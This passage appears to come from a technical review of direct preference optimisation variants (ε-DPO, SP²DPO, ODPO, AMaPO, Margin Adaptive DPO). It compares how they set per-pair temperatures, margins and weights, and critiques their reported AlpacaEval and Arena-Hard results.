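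With ε = 0.01, the highest and lowest β in a batch differ by only 2%, so varying β from pair to pair can have little effect. The shared β can change much more over training. An epoch of 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 has about 470 steps, and lowering β by 1% at every step would divide it by more than 100. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for one global β. One could test this by taking the β schedule from an ε-DPO run and giving every pair the same β at each step, but Lee and colleagues do not report this comparison.

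On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. With the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B, it reached 35.6% against DPO's 26.8%, but on Arena-Hard it scored only 17.2% against DPO's 16.3%. The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues, and ε-DPO started from the β that they had found best for DPO. Lee and colleagues also searched 12 combinations of learning rate and ε for ε-DPO. In a fairer test, they trained Gemma-2-2B with each method at four values of β, and ε-DPO's best result still beat DPO's.

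### Letting language models set β in advance

A policy's log-probabilities are an unreliable guide to quality, so one could ask an outside judge instead. To set the per-pair β in *SP²DPO*, He and colleagues had three language models rate each pair before training, using three different prompts. The ratings cover the size of the difference, m, and the confidence that the label is right, c, both from 0 to 1. Each pair's temperature is then

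$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\, m c$$

The default version takes the median over prompts and then averages over the three models. A serious factual error rated 0.9 on both scales gets β = 0.25. A stylistic difference with m = 0.2 and c = 0.5 gets β = 0.057.

This method gives clear pairs a higher β, as β-DPO does, but for the opposite reason. Wu and colleagues raise β to be cautious with pairs that teach little, whereas He and colleagues raise it to strengthen the update on the pairs that matter most. But a higher β strengthens the update on a pair only until its gap has widened.

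He and colleagues prove that no fixed set of loss weights can reproduce this reversal, because a weight multiplies a pair's push by the same factor at every gap.

The baselines were DPO at the best of three fixed β values (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and a control that drew each pair's β at random. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO, tuned β (%) | Random β (%) | Default ratings (%) | Best rating setup (%) |
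|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |

The ratings are informative, since the default version beat random values by 0.8 to 2.2 points. But it did not beat a single tuned β on any of the three models where He and colleagues tested it. The last column shows the best of many combinations of annotator and prompt, chosen on the test benchmark, so its two small wins are probably overstated. The baseline β was chosen from only three values, none below 0.1. The method's practical advantage is that it avoids retuning β for each model, but it requires annotating 60,000 pairs.

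### An easy pair and a hard pair

One can also keep β fixed and vary the target margin. Some datasets record how strongly judges preferred the winner, and in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (ODPO), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) use that strength to set the target margin, which they call the offset. A simple version scores strength as k = 1, 2 or 3 and sets γ in proportion to k.

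We can compare the two approaches on an easy pair, where 90% of judges agree and k = 3, and a hard pair, where 60% agree and k = 1. The policy's current gap is 20 on the easy pair and 2 on the hard pair. The temperature rule is β-DPO's, applied to each pair with β₀ = 0.1, a = 0.6 and $M_0$ = 1.1. The margin rule keeps β = 0.1 and sets γ = 0.5k.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| β under the temperature rule | 0.154 | 0.046 |
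| γ under the margin rule | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Current push, plain DPO | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| Current push, temperature rule | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Current push, margin rule | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| Best gap, plain DPO | 22 | 4.1 |
| Best gap, temperature rule | 14 | 8.8 |
| Best gap, margin rule | 36 | 5.3 |

The best gaps assume many labels per pair and hold each β at the value shown.

On the easy pair, the temperature rule nearly halves the push and narrows the final gap, while the margin rule triples the push and widens the gap. On the hard pair, both rules widen the final gap, but the temperature rule starts with half of DPO's push, even though a low β is described as aggressive.

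The right choice depends on why the pair is easy. If the winner is much better, a wide gap reflects that difference. But if the policy already separates the two answers, widening the gap further achieves little and may add drift.

### Margins for misranked pairs

*AMaPO* (AAAI 2026) gives the largest margins to the pairs that the policy ranks worst. It identifies two problems with earlier methods. A correctly ranked pair that hasn't reached its margin still gets a large gradient, and a misranked pair that has passed a negative margin gets a small one. DPO can have both problems because its reference term can be positive or negative, but SimPO can have only the first because its margin is always positive.

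The proposed loss keeps SimPO's per-token rewards. Write r for the preferred answer's lead in reward, and μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of r in the batch. The margin is then

$$\text{margin} = \begin{cases} \beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu\right)$$

With β = 3, μ = 1 and s = 2, a misranked pair at r = −1 gets a margin of 8.2, while a pair at r = 3 gets none. Oddly, the margin jumps from 0 to at least β as r drops below the batch average, and if μ is negative, as it can be when the policy misranks most pairs, the pairs above the average get the margins instead.

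| Starting model | SimPO (%) | AMaPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 32.1 | 34.5 |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The paper describes its baselines as thoroughly tuned, but their scores match those Meng and colleagues had already published. Some of the gain over DPO may therefore disappear with retuning, as it did for other methods.

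The ablations also support the analysis only in part. On the base version of Llama 3, removing the normalisation and the exponential lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 20.7%. On the instruct version, the same change raised it from 46.1% to 47.2%, and removing the zero margin for well-ranked pairs raised it to 48.6%. MT-Bench scores fell slightly in both cases. The method improved ranking more consistently, though better ranking does not guarantee better writing. For the base version of Mistral, ranking accuracy on unfamiliar prompts with unfamiliar answers was 83.0%, compared with 75.9% under SimPO.

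### Margins with a scale for each prompt

Judges may be less consistent on vague prompts than on precise ones. Kruzhilov's noise scale allows for such differences between datasets, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* learns a scale q for each prompt. It tests two places to put q inside the logistic function:

$$\frac{\beta h - \gamma_k}{q} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\beta h}{q} - \gamma_k$$

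Under the left-hand form, a pair reaches its target when βh equals the strength margin γ_k, and q only changes how sharply the loss responds around that point. Under the right-hand form, the target is qγ_k, so noisier prompts need a larger βh.

Estimating q is difficult because 97% of the prompts in the main dataset, HelpSteer3, have only one distinct pair of answers. The method therefore trains five helper policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and records each policy's gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict q, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. According to the paper, q may reflect the helpers' errors as well as the judges' uncertainty.

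The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 prompts, as scored by a reward model.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ODPO | 52.8 |
| Strength margin only | 54.8 |
| Strength margin and learned scale | 55.8 |
| Strength margin, per-token average | 56.6 |
| SimPO | 58.9 |
| Strength margin and learned scale, per-token average | 65.3 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3.4 points either way. The strength margin alone gave a small gain at most, and almost none on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The learned scale added nearly nine points when combined with averaging over tokens, but only one point without averaging. On AlpacaEval 2-style comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the full method scored 21.6%, against 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO.

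The control without a learned scale shows that the strength labels don't explain the whole gain. However, each method had only one training run, the baselines were not fully retuned, and the helper policies add considerable computation. Repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of the nine points is due to chance.

### Weights from a reward model

*Margin Adaptive DPO* keeps one β and no target margin, and instead multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. It first trains a reward model on the same preference data. If that model scores the labelled winner ahead by m, the weight is

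$$w(m) = \frac{\sigma(c\,m)}{\sigma(m)}$$

The coefficient c is above 1 for differences smaller than a threshold and below 1 for larger ones. The weight returns to 1 if the reward model contradicts the label by more than the threshold.

The paper describes this as amplifying hard pairs and damping easy ones, but the numbers in the table suggest a different interpretation. The table uses a threshold of 7 and a maximum c of 4, both from the paper's stability test, and assumes a minimum c of 0 and a transition steepness of 1.

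| Reward model's lead for the labelled winner | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| −4 | below 0.001 |
| −10 | 1.00 |

A close pair's weight rises at most moderately if the reward model's ranking matches the label, and falls almost to zero if the ranking contradicts it. Much of the "amplification" therefore amounts to removing suspect labels. The damping of easy pairs is milder. Their weight never falls below one half, so given many labels, the damping can lower a pair's best βh by at most log 2, or 0.69.

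The experiments fit this reading. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, the method's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31–35% against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and 2–11% against β-DPO. Every method had its β tuned over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so an untuned β is unlikely to explain these gains. Against the untrained model, the net win rate was 42–45% for DPO, 48–52% with damping alone, and 80–83% with amplification alone.

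The main comparison leaves out DPO trained only on pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. That baseline would use the same extra information from the reward model, but no weights that depend on the size of the margin. Without it, we can't tell how much of the large gain comes from adapting to each pair and how much comes from cleaning the data.

### Wrong labels and better labels

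A misranked pair may be a valuable correction or a labelling error, and we cannot tell which from the policy's log-probabilities. ε-DPO and AMaPO both tend to strengthen the updates from such pairs, which also gives wrong labels more influence. Wu and colleagues found it helpful to do the opposite. Of the gradient-based filters they compared, the best dropped the 20% of pairs in each batch with the largest gradients, and they suspect many of those pairs were mislabelled.

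*Margin Adaptive DPO* tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing 30% of the training pairs, all of which had a clear preference according to the reward model. The gradients stayed about as small as DPO's. But the method gives these pairs a weight of 1, so it treats them as DPO does. The experiment also did not measure the quality of the resulting text.

Strength labels offer some protection against wrong labels because strong preferences are more reliable. In HelpSteer3, when the other judges all chose the same winner, the remaining judge agreed with them 96.4% of the time if their average preference was weak and every time if it was strong. ODPO-style margins therefore put extra weight on the labels least likely to be wrong, though this check excludes pairs on which the other judges disagreed.

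Improving the labels may matter more than any of these rules. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with SimPO on answers ranked by either PairRM or a stronger reward model, ArmoRM.

| Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| β per batch | 45.7 | 54.9 |
| β per pair | 43.8 | 49.1 |

Changing the reward model added 9 points to the win rate, although Meng and colleagues also chose new values of β and γ for the better labels. With either set of labels, varying β by batch added about 1 point and varying it by pair lowered the win rate.
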